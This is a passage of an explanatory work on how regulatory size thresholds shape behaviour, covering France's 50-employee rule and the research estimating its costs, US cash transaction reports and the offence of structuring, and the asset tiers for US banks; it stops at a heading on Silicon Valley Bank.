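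When *r* is 0.8, a firm cuts its workforce by about 5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the cost of labour, so a 2.3 per cent rise leads to a cut of about 11 per cent. In the French data, the number of firms above any given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 0.8. Shrinking all the larger firms by 11 per cent therefore leaves 0.89^0.8, or about 91 per cent, of the firms otherwise expected from the line at each size. Garicano and colleagues reverse this calculation, inferring a tax of 2.3 per cent from a drop of about 9 per cent.

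The estimated lump sum *F* is minus 0.94 of one worker's annual wage. A 2.3 per cent tax on 50 workers comes to 1.15 wages, so crossing the threshold costs a firm only about 0.21 of a wage a year, and each further worker adds 0.023. Garicano and colleagues suggest that firms recover some of the cost because the records they must keep also help them run the business. The negative estimate could also mean that the peak at 49 is smaller than the tax alone would produce, so the model needs an offsetting benefit to fit it.

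The estimate also depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 0.9, the estimated tax falls to 0.7 per cent, and if *r* is 0.5, it rises to 5.9 per cent. Values of *r* estimated from the firms' own accounts give taxes of 1.6 and 2.4 per cent.

### From the tax to a share of GDP

The duties reduce larger firms' demand for workers, which pushes down wages. If wages can fall freely, small firms respond by growing about 9 per cent, while large firms shrink by 2.5 per cent. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss in this case at 1.3 per cent of GDP.

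Almost all of that is the cost of complying. The output lost because people work in firms of the wrong size is 0.02 per cent of GDP. The rest is a loss only if works councils, safety committees and the other duties benefit nobody. Garicano and colleagues found no sign that workers in firms above the threshold accept lower pay in return for these protections. They concede that others may benefit, for example if safety committees prevent accidents and save the health service money.

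In France, the minimum wage and collective agreements limit how far wages can fall. Garicano and colleagues assume that wages fall by 70 per cent of the amount they would if they were fully flexible. The loss then rises to 3.4 per cent of GDP, and about 140,000 jobs disappear. They chose 70 per cent so that the model would match the gap between French and American unemployment. Two other methods gave 67 and 62 per cent, and somewhat larger losses. In a version where firms can replace workers with machines, the loss is about 2.5 per cent. More than half of the 3.4 per cent loss comes from how the French labour market adjusts, which can't be inferred from firm sizes alone.

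### A one-off cost of crossing

Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, explain the same peak with a different kind of cost. In their model, a firm pays a lump sum the first time it reaches 50 employees and a small payroll tax while it stays above that threshold. They estimate the lump sum at about one year's average salary and the tax at 0.04 per cent.

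The two models give fairly close costs for a firm with 60 employees. Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply a cost of 0.44 salaries every year, while those of Gourio and Roys imply one salary at the start and about 0.02 a year afterwards. For a firm with 500 employees, the first model gives more than ten salaries a year and the second gives 0.2. Both models fit the bunching near 50 employees, so the bunching is little help in estimating what the rule costs large firms. Garicano and colleagues get their figure for large firms from the lower line above the gap.

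The economic consequences differ just as much. Gourio and Roys find that removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent if the number of firms stayed the same, but by about a tenth of that if the number could adjust.

Garicano and colleagues object that a firm that has already paid a one-off cost has no reason to avoid the threshold again. They looked at firms that had employed 50 or more people at some point in the previous five years and still found a spike at 49. This is a good argument as long as the firms that reported 49 employees really had 49.

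### Two counts of the same employees

French employers also report each employee's pay, hours and dates of employment to the social security system. Errors can bring heavy fines, and employees need the record for their pensions. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier had noticed that the ratio of firms with 49 employees to firms with 50 was 2.4 in the tax data but 1.2 in these records. They suspected that firms were under-declaring employees on their tax returns but couldn't see why, since the headcount on the return doesn't affect the tax.

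Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, investigated the discrepancy. On the tax form, firms are supposed to report their average number of employees on the last day of each quarter. The researchers calculated the same average from the social security records for 2002 to 2015. The recalculated sizes show no peak at 49 employees and no drop at 50.

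They then compared the two figures for each firm. Only 10 to 20 per cent of firms declared exactly the rebuilt number, so ordinary errors are common in the tax data. But the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern still visible in firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random errors would not cluster at 49, and firms that declared too many employees showed no such pattern.

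Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false figures could matter much, citing the risk of fines and prison and France's 2,190 inspectors in 2009. Askenazy and colleagues reply that none of those inspectors had a reason to check this number. The tax office doesn't use it to calculate tax, and labour law relies on a different count, in full-time equivalents. Askenazy and colleagues also went through thousands of pages of labour inspectorate reports and found no sign that inspectors verified firm size.

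Declaring 49 employees can still benefit a firm, because unions looking for firms that ought to have a works council must rely largely on the declared figure. That figure becomes public when a firm files its accounts, whereas the legal count requires details of contracts and hours that outsiders and most employees cannot see. Between 2011 and 2015, about 25 per cent of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council or held an election for one by the following year, compared with about 60 per cent of those that declared just over 50. The share did not jump at 50 employees on the rebuilt legal count, and even at about 70 employees, more than half of firms had not reported an election. Payments under profit-sharing schemes followed the same pattern.

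Part of the jump may reflect reverse causation, because a firm that already has a works council gains less by declaring 49 employees. Either way, many firms above the legal threshold did not fulfil the duties. The legal count was also hard to establish in a dispute. Askenazy and colleagues describe a case over profit-sharing for 2005 in which one auditor found 50.31 employees in November 2004 and another found 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the case in June 2017.

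### What is left of the cost estimates

If many of the firms at 49 in the tax data really employ 52 or 60 people, the peak mainly reflects how firms report their size, and it can't be used to measure how much growth France has lost. It still suggests that managers dislike the duties. Askenazy and colleagues add that managers may resist a works council because it limits their own authority, even if it costs the firm little.

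Garicano and colleagues have a partial answer. They re-estimated their model with two measures from the social security records. The lump sum changed, but the cost per worker barely did, because it depends on the drop across all larger firms rather than on the peak. This is a substantial reply, since a firm with 300 employees can't pass for one with 49. They also infer the cost from firms' behavior rather than from the text of the law, so weak enforcement should already have lowered their estimate.

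But the result then depends on the assumption that the line would be straight without the rule. The better data show no visible break at 50, so the estimate of the tax comes from comparing the actual number of firms with 100 or 500 employees with the number extrapolated from smaller firms. Anything else that bends the line by 9 per cent, such as difficulty in raising capital or finding managers, would look like a cost of the rule. Elasticities estimated from bunching at a kink have a similar weakness.

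Garicano and colleagues also point to real changes just below the threshold. Annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710, and investment per worker jumps near 50, which would suggest that firms are getting more done without hiring. But a firm with 55 employees that declares 49 will show 12 per cent more investment per declared worker without having changed anything, so figures that divide by declared employment can't distinguish real changes from underreporting. Underreporting could also explain the spike among firms that had previously been above 50, which weakens the case against Gourio and Roys.

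There was less evidence that businesses split into subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Independent firms showed the same break at 50 employees as subsidiaries did, so splitting can't explain all of it. The break was less pronounced when employees were counted across all of a group's subsidiaries, which could mean that some groups had divided their workforce to stay below the threshold.

Askenazy and colleagues tested directly whether the threshold holds back growth. Firms that declared 49 employees grew no more slowly, on the rebuilt count, than firms that declared 50 or more. Among firms with 50 to 54 actual employees, those that declared fewer than 50 later grew at a similar rate to those that didn't. The two groups' earlier growth had been quite different, though, so Askenazy and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the threshold is harmless.

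Firms that declared 40 to 49 employees made a profit of about 6,400 euros per employee a year, compared with about 5,300 for firms above the threshold. For a firm with 50 people, the difference is about 55,000 euros. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about 40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, which seems too high. They value a works council's budget of 0.2 per cent of payroll at 29,000 euros, which would mean an average salary cost of 290,000 euros per employee. At the 20 euros an hour they use elsewhere, the budget is about 3,000 euros, and the two duties then account for roughly 30,000 of the 55,000. Most of that is profit-sharing, which moves money from owners to employees and so is not a loss to the economy as wasted time is.

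### Innovation near the threshold

A rule that discourages growth could also discourage the inventions that lead to it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen study this in France in *The impact of regulation on innovation* (2021). In Askenazy and colleagues' summary of the argument, firms just below the threshold avoid innovations that might make them grow past it. Garicano and colleagues had raised this possibility earlier, adding that the rule might favour radical inventions over incremental ones. The gains from growing from 48 to 52 employees may not outweigh the added duties, but the gains from growing to 200 easily would.

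The mechanism is plausible, but Askenazy and colleagues point out that this study also measures size only by what employers declare, so the firms at 49 in the tax data include larger firms that left some employees out. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same research, reports that firms that under-declare have weaker economic performance than comparable firms that don't, and that the difference goes back five to ten years. If such firms also innovate less, innovation would dip among firms just below the threshold even if none of them gave up an invention to stay small. Repeating the comparison with reconstructed firm sizes would help to separate the two explanations.

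### The five-year rule of 2019

According to Askenazy and colleagues, estimates like those of Garicano and colleagues helped to justify the reform of size thresholds in the PACTE law of May 2019, a wide-ranging law on business growth. From 1 January 2020, the law grouped most thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and applied the social security system's employee count to many more duties. Since 2018, the agencies that collect contributions have sent firms this count, so employers no longer have to work it out alone.

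The law also delays the duties until a firm has been at or above a threshold for five consecutive calendar years. One full calendar year below the threshold cancels the duties, and they return only after another five consecutive years at or above it. If a firm has 52 employees from 2020 to 2023, 48 in 2024 and 52 again from 2025, the count restarts in 2025 and the duties cannot begin before 2030.

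The old rules also allowed some delay. A firm needed a works council only after exceeding 50 employees in at least 12 months out of three years, and it then had a year to organise the election. A five-year delay is a much bigger concession. If a manager discounts future costs at 15 per cent a year, which Garicano and colleagues consider realistic for small firms, postponing a permanent annual cost by five years halves its present value. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same delay reduces the present value by only about a fifth.

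The reset may weaken this effect. A firm with 51 employees in its fifth year could cut two jobs, spend a year at 49 and gain at least five more years without the duties. For firms that can easily keep their headcount near 50, the incentive to stay below the threshold would return every fifth year. A firm with 80 employees would have to shrink too much for this to be worthwhile.

Profit-sharing is among the duties that now take effect only after a five-year delay. But Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, explain that the labour code's own method of counting employees still governs the appointment of union delegates and the social and economic committee, which replaced the works council. This suggests that the five-year delay does not cover them either. If so, the reform left out the duty that some managers may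 resent most, the committee, because it gives employees a say in how the firm is run.

In an April 2025 study, Mikayelyan and colleagues at France Stratégie, the French government strategy body that leads the official evaluation of the law, examined both sets of records for 2015 to 2022. In the social security data, they found no marked crowding just below 50 before or after the reform. In the tax data, the peak shrank but remained. For every 100 firms that declared 48 or 49 employees, 38 declared 50 or 51 in 2017, 45 in 2019 and 52 in 2022. The reform may have made managers less anxious about declaring their true size, and the official count sent to firms since 2018 may have made false figures harder to justify. The ratio began rising before the five-year rule took effect, so the rule can't explain all of the increase.

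They did find a broader effect in the social security records. They fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to firms with 12 to 150 employees, leaving out those between 30 and 70. On average, there were about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicted. If all these extra firms had crossed the threshold in 2018, France would have had 15 per cent more firms with 50 or more employees. Firms in this range were also slightly less likely to grow. Of those with 46 to 49 employees in 2015, 39 per cent had reached 50 three years later, while 48 per cent of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60.

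This pattern would fit a threshold that makes managers cautious long before they reach it, although anything else that holds back medium-sized firms would produce it too. It also counts against an earlier, more reassuring estimate by Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier. They found that if the duties at 10, 20 and 50 employees came in gradually instead of all at once, the share of firms with 50 to 249 employees would rise only from 0.81 to 0.87 per cent. They regarded this as an upper bound because they had used the tax data, where the jumps are largest. But their model assumed that the thresholds affect only firms within a few employees of them, so it would have missed an effect that starts at 30.

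The surplus of firms did not shrink after the reform. It was 4,828 in 2015, 4,137 in 2018 and 4,792 in 2022. More firms of all sizes were growing by then, and Mikayelyan and colleagues think a strong job market is the most likely reason. They found no signs that firms were creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or relying on trainees and apprentices to stay below the threshold, but they had no suitable data on outsourcing.

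None of these studies estimates the causal effect of the five-year rule. The rule took effect nationwide in the year the pandemic began, which leaves no obvious group of unaffected firms for comparison. The data also end in 2022, too early to show whether firms shrink as their fifth year approaches, because a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not owe the delayed duties before 2025.

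## Cash reports at 10,000 dollars in the United States

French firms that reach 50 employees take on duties that cost money every year. An American who deposits more than 10,000 dollars in cash pays no tax or fee, but the bank sends the government a report. Although this threshold triggers only paperwork, people do avoid it, which takes no more than a second trip to the bank. Enough people do so that Congress has made it a crime, and banks report suspected cases hundreds of thousands of times a year.

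### What a report contains and costs

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, must file a currency transaction report whenever someone deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than 10,000 dollars in cash in a day. They must file even if the customer has done nothing suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search.

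The form has 57 fields, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bank gives the name, address and identification number of the person who handled the cash and of anyone that person was acting for. It must also give details such as occupation and gender if it knows them.

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a report takes about eight minutes, which GAO converted into a cost of 3.40 dollars. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, but others put the cost between 10 and 81 dollars because staff check the forms before filing. One said the branch manager's review alone could take 45 minutes. Financial institutions filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, so the total cost is about 71 million dollars at 3.40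 dollars per report and 1.7 billion dollars at 81 dollars per report. The higher figure is unlikely to apply to every report, since three large banks file nearly 30 per cent of them and can spread the cost of software over millions of reports.

For most customers, a report means a few minutes at the counter and some loss of privacy. Some employees who bring in their employer's takings refuse to give their details, or leave. For a drug dealer or someone hiding income from the tax office, a report could lead to prison. The threshold is therefore a notch whose size depends on what the customer has to hide.

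Splitting a cash deposit is also much easier than splitting a business. The large Japanese firms that apparently divided themselves to qualify for simpler VAT rules had to set up new companies, while a bank customer only has to make two smaller deposits. Bankers told GAO that some customers who are uneasy about giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. Some are criminals, but others may think that a report amounts to an accusation or want to save the bank paperwork.

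### How splitting became an offence

The original law placed the duty to report on the bank, and courts disagreed about whether a customer who kept each deposit small had broken it. In 1986 Congress made dividing cash transactions to evade a report a crime, called structuring. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, and the law applies even if the money is lawful and the owner has paid tax on it. A shopkeeper may deposit 9,000 dollars because that was the week's takings, but commits a crime by holding back 3,000 from takings of 12,000 to prevent a report.

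The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so prosecutors have to prove what the customer knew. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler with a large casino debt, had bought bank cheques for just under 10,000 dollars each. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still show that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

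### Adding up deposits and reporting suspicions

Two other rules address splitting without requiring a prosecution. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together cash transactions they know are by or for the same person on the same business day. If a shop deposits 6,000 dollars at one branch in the morning and 5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must report 11,000.

Because a bank may not know in the morning that a second deposit will follow, this rule leads some banks to record who makes every cash transaction. One large bank starts at 500 dollars. Three other large banks interpret the rule differently and do not collect this information below 10,000 dollars. Combined reports can also be hard to use. One large bank described reports that covered more than 750 people and businesses, and investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions.

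The other rule covers patterns that never add up to 10,000 dollars in a day. In 1992 Congress allowed the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, in which a bank explains why it thinks a transaction may involve a crime. Deposits that look deliberately split are one reason to file. The threshold for these reports is 2,000 or 5,000 dollars, depending on the circumstances, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), a statement from Senator John Kennedy's office.

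Splitting can therefore leave a customer worse off. It avoids a routine form that probably no investigator would have opened, but it may prompt a report that describes the customer as a possible criminal.

### How much investigators use the reports

Financial institutions filed more than 167 million currency transaction reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023. By the end of that period, investigators had opened or downloaded about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also hold copies on their own systems. Counting use of both the portal and these systems, GAO found that investigators accessed less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

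These counts can overstate or understate use, because an investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read the main details on a results page without leaving a record. The reports can also be useful even if few are accessed, because nobody knows in advance which names an investigator will need to search for. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 per cent of law enforcement agencies called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, but 64 per cent said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports on matters other than splitting.

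Data from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, suggest that cash reports help with existing cases much more than they start new ones. In fiscal year 2025, nearly 67 per cent of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in a currency transaction report, according to the IRS, but only 11.7 per cent of investigations began with any filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows that 89.3 per cent of those began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 per cent with a currency transaction report, so currency transaction reports started about one investigation in a hundred. In fiscal years 2020 to 2022, they started about 35 cases a year at the IRS, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed. Few other agencies keep such figures.

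Investigators access reports of suspected splitting, or structuring, at a far higher rate than routine reports. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and investigators accessed these reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. These figures don't give the share of reports that investigators read, because one report can list several instances and several investigators can open the same report.

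Many officials told GAO that this is part of the purpose. Criminals know about the threshold, and their efforts to stay below it create patterns that banks notice. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if its targets never cross it, as long as someone monitors the activity below it. But suspicious activity reports can't show how much bunching there is, because they count only what bank staff found suspicious. They leave out splitting that nobody noticed and include innocent customers who happened to deposit 9,000 dollars several times.

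### Lawful money and the limits on seizures

One objection to the offence is that it catches people who have nothing to hide. The government could also use civil forfeiture to take property linked to an offence without convicting or even charging the owner. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly 33,000 dollars from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits below 10,000 dollars because she believed larger ones made extra work for the bank. The government never charged her, and it gave up its claim to the money in late 2014.

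Her case was not unusual. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money had been legally obtained in roughly nine out of ten structuring seizures in its sample. Structuring cases are easy to build because the bank's records show the pattern of deposits and investigators don't have to prove any underlying crime.

The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted its own limits in 2015. Congress wrote the IRS restriction into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the offence, so a person who splits lawful money to avoid a report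 can still face prosecution.

### The border orders of 2025 and 2026

The Treasury can lower the threshold in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. It did so in March 2025 through FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025). From 14 April, the order required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of more than 200 dollars, instead of the usual 10,000 (FinCEN, 2025). It was part of a campaign against Mexican drug cartels.

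Businesses in both states sued, arguing among other things that the number of reports would overwhelm small shops. In September 2025 FinCEN replaced the order with one that started at 1,000 dollars. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs until 1 March 2027 and covers areas in five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico. Businesses must check the customer's identification before completing the transaction, even if they know the customer well. The order instructs them to ignore any warning from FinCEN's filing system that the amount is below 10,000 dollars.

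Courts have barred the government from applying the March 2025 order to certain businesses in Texas, and the current order exempts those businesses while the injunctions last. Two shops on the same street can therefore have different duties, and a customer who wants to avoid a report can choose the exempt one. The order also excludes banks and any other services that a covered shop offers, such as retail sales (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026).

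Lowering the threshold changes who has a reason to split payments. Someone with 8,000 dollars could normally pay it in at once without a report. Under the 200-dollar order, avoiding a report would have taken 40 payments, which is slow and conspicuous. But the order also gave anyone sending 300 dollars to relatives a reason to split it, which took only two payments. FinCEN evidently expected some of this, because in the first order it asked businesses to report customers who seemed to be evading the 200-dollar threshold, and in the current order it makes the same request for the 1,000-dollar threshold.

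In the current order, FinCEN doesn't state how many reports the earlier orders produced, or whether customers split their payments or went elsewhere. It could now study how customers responded, at least in part. It normally has no record of ordinary transactions below 10,000 dollars, but the border reports should give it a fairly full count from 1,000 dollars upward at the businesses covered, which would show whether payments bunch just under 10,000. The count would miss customers who now stay below 1,000 dollars to avoid the order.

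### Proposals to raise the general threshold

Members of Congress were trying to raise the threshold in the rest of the country while FinCEN was lowering it along the border. The Treasury set the figure of 10,000 dollars in 1972, which GAO calculates was equivalent to about 72,880 dollars in 2023. Inflation had cut the real threshold by 86 per cent over that period. Reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, although better software for spotting related deposits probably explains part of the increase.

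The Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, a House bill that a committee approved in January 2026, would raise the threshold to 30,000 dollars and update it every five years. Kennedy's Senate bill would raise it to the same amount and would also raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports. Like the bills on cloud computing, both will lapse at the end of this Congress unless they pass. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least 30,000 dollars.

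GAO estimates that a threshold of 20,000 dollars would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65 per cent, and an inflation-adjusted threshold by at least 90 per cent. If the sizes of large cash transactions follow a power law, as French firm sizes roughly do, the 65 per cent figure implies that a threshold of 30,000 dollars would have cut reports by about 80 per cent.

Barry Loudermilk, who sponsored the House bill, claims in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) that it would reduce the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60 to 80 per cent. That is plausible for the cost of filing cash reports but not for the total cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. In a survey of bankers reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2024), just over a quarter of respondents said that cash reports made up between 25 and 50 per cent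 of that total. Even a bank at the top of that range would cut its total cost by only about 40 per cent if it filed 80 per cent fewer reports.

Law enforcement agencies mostly oppose raising the threshold. An estimated 76 per cent told GAO that this would harm their ability to fight crime. Homeland Security investigators said the change could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold. GAO nevertheless concluded that the Treasury could reduce the number of reports without making them less useful, but the IRS's criminal investigators disagreed.

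GAO's figures partly support the investigators. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4 per cent of the reports on amounts above 50,000 dollars and 2.2 per cent of those below, which is not a large difference. More than half of the reports they accessed were for 20,000 dollars or less, because reports of that size are so common. A higher threshold would therefore remove many reports that investigators use, and the case for raising it depends on whether they could find the same information elsewhere.

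The effect on splitting would also be mixed. A shopkeeper with 24,000 dollars would no longer have a reason to split it, and GAO expects that banks might file fewer reports of structuring. But someone with 100,000 dollars of drug money could avoid a report with four deposits instead of ten, and a bank would be less likely to notice four.

The reporting duty could also vary with the customer. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group, has proposed a shorter form for long-standing members who pose little risk. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher thresholds that would reflect how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The Treasury's FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to tighten a related rule by collecting identifying information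 on much smaller cross-border transfers, Keely reported in November in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026).

Banks can already exempt some customers from cash reports, including companies listed on the main stock exchanges and certain other businesses, but they seldom do. Large and regional banks told GAO that exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more legal risk than filing the reports, partly because banks have to review most exempt businesses every year. A lighter duty for trusted customers will save banks money only if checking who qualifies costs less than filing the reports.

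## Size tiers for US banks and listed companies

In 2018 and 2019, the United States replaced one large jump in bank regulation with several smaller steps and gave banks time to prepare for each. Some banks had previously kept their assets just below 10 or 50 billion dollars, and bunching at those thresholds then declined. But the new, lighter tier also covered Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 before several of the tier's requirements had taken effect for it. Listed companies have a similar threshold at 75 million dollars, with up to five years' relief for newly listed companies.

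### Duties at 10 and 50 billion dollars

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, sorted banks by their total assets, mainly the loans they have made and the securities they own. A bank with more than $10 billion of assets had to set up a risk committee and run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imagined recession. It also had to report to a new consumer protection agency, and the law capped the fees it could charge shops for debit card payments. Above $50 billion, a bank needed more capital to absorb losses and more assets it could quickly turn into cash. It faced further stress tests and had to write an annual plan for winding itself up if it failed.

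*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) explains that these duties used different measures of size. The stress test used average assets over four quarters, the fee cap used assets at the end of the year, and the consumer agency generally began supervising a bank only after four consecutive quarters above the threshold. An average is harder for a bank to manage than a figure for a single date. For example, a bank that reports 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 and 9.9 billion dollars over a year has an average of 10.2 billion, so it has to run stress tests, but shrinking in the last quarter gets it out of the other two duties.

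### What the bunching implies about cost

Alvero and colleagues used about 39,000 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2019, from US banks with at least $1 billion in assets. For several asset sizes, they divided the number of banks just above that size by the number just below it. Dodd-Frank created thresholds at only two of these sizes.

| Assets (billion dollars) | Dodd-Frank threshold? | Ratio before the Act | Ratio after the Act |
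|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| 20 | No | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 30 | No | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 40 | No | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 50 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The change at 10 billion dollars is large. The evidence at 50 billion is weaker, because the ratio fell by 35 per cent there but also fell by 24 per cent at 20 billion, where no rule began.

To turn the bunching into a cost, Alvero and colleagues treat regulation as a tax on all of a bank's profits once it crosses the threshold. A bank that would prefer to be slightly larger than the threshold can avoid the tax by staying small, but it gives up some profit. If *S* is the bank's preferred size, *L* is the threshold and *d* is the natural logarithm of *S*/*L*, the share of profit it gives up is

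1 − (1 + *d*) × exp(−*d*)

As in the French model, this loss equals the tax for one bank, which is therefore indifferent between staying small and crossing. Alvero and colleagues estimate from the distribution of sizes that this bank would have had 10.97 billion dollars of assets without the rule, which makes *d* 0.093 and the tax about 0.41 per cent of profits. At the 50 billion threshold, the corresponding size is 52.4 billion and the additional tax is 0.11 per cent.

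The tax is small because a bank close to its preferred size earns very little on its last few loans, so giving up 9 per cent of its assets reduces its profit by less than half a per cent. The estimate is also sensitive to how far banks move down. If they moved down from as high as 12 billion dollars, the same formula would give a tax of 1.5 per cent.

US banks' profits averaged about 1.6 per cent of assets a year, so the cost is about 650,000 dollars a year for a bank with 10 billion dollars of assets. A bank with 50 billion dollars of assets pays both taxes, which cost it 4.16 million dollars a year, enough to pay the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

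Banks' own figures are much higher. A survey of ten banks by *Bank Director*, a trade magazine, put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9 per cent of profits. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate such figures to win relief. When they compared the accounts of banks above and below 10 billion dollars in assets, they found almost no increase in legal, auditing or staff costs after the Act. They don't conclude that the rules cost nothing, because some costs, such as holding more capital, never appear as an expense, and the banks with the most to lose may have stayed below the threshold.

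Alvero and colleagues' own estimate of the cost could be too low. In their model, no bank should have between $10 billion and $10.97 billion of assets, but for every 100 banks just below the threshold there were 42 just above it. They attribute this to random changes in deposits and to the different measures of size. If those 42 were instead unable to adjust, like many Pakistani taxpayers, the bunching understates the cost. But banks can adjust more easily than wage earners, since they can sell securities or borrow less in the wholesale market. The bunching also appeared soon after the Act, and leaving out the first three years barely changed the estimate.

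### Slowing down and merging

Most banks want to grow, so bunching may be temporary for them. Assets in the sample grew by an average of 7.7 per cent a year. At that rate, a bank's preferred size would grow from 10 to 10.97 billion dollars in about 15 months. Under the model, the bank would then accept the duties.

Banks near the Dodd-Frank thresholds cut their assets and lending, according to research by Bouwman, Hu and Johnson that Alvero and colleagues cite. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, however, the rules reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by only 0.02 per cent. Banks with more than 50 billion dollars of assets gained a little market share because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer new banks opened.

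A much lower threshold had a similar effect. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend throughout the areas where they take deposits. Under a 1995 reform, banks with at least $250 million in assets had to pass a more demanding lending test, as well as tests of their investments and services. Poor results could count against a bank that wanted to open a branch or buy a competitor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes banks that slowed their growth to stay just below the threshold, which suggests they considered the tests more costly than the business they gave up.

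A bank can also respond to a threshold by merging, which lets it cross by a wide margin and spread the cost of the new duties over more assets. If those duties cost 5 million dollars a year whatever a bank's size, a bank that grows from 49 to 51 billion dollars spreads the cost over 2 billion of extra assets, while one that reaches 64 billion by buying a competitor spreads it over 15 billion. New York Community Bancorp, which had kept its assets just below 50 billion dollars, agreed in 2015 to buy Astoria Financial, which would have taken it to about 64 billion. The two banks abandoned the plan at the end of 2016. Alvero and colleagues' model leaves out this motive because it treats the cost as a share of profits, so crossing by a wide margin does not make the cost proportionally smaller.

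### The tiers of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in total assets. It let the Federal Reserve decide which of those rules should still apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories based on total assets and measures of risk.

| Category | Banks covered | Fed stress test | Liquidity coverage requirement |
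|---|---|---|---|
| I | Largest, globally important US banks | Every year | Full |
| II | Assets of 700 billion dollars or more, or cross-border activity of 75 billion or more | Every year | Full |
| III | Assets of 250 billion dollars or more, or 75 billion or more on one of three other risk measures | Every year | Full or 85 per cent |
| IV | Other banks with assets of 100 billion dollars or more | Every two years | None, or 70 per cent for heavy users of short-term wholesale funding |

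The liquidity coverage requirement makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals and other payments it would face in a 30-day crisis. The additional risk measures make bunching harder, because a bank that limits its total assets can still move up a category through its foreign business or its funding.

The 2018 law also ended compulsory company-run stress tests for most banks below 250 billion dollars, but it kept the cap on debit card fees for banks above 10 billion. Alvero and colleagues repeated their estimate with data from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. The cost at the 10 billion dollar threshold fell from 0.41 to 0.22 per cent of profits, and the cost at 50 billion almost disappeared. These results cover only six quarters, and the fall at 10 billion is small enough that it could be due to chance.

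This evidence doesn't show that several small steps cause less bunching than one large one. Bunching at $50 billion declined after most of the duties at that threshold were removed. To compare the two designs, researchers would also have to measure bunching at the new $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds, but the US has too few banks of that size for a reliable count.

### Silicon Valley Bank in the lighter tier

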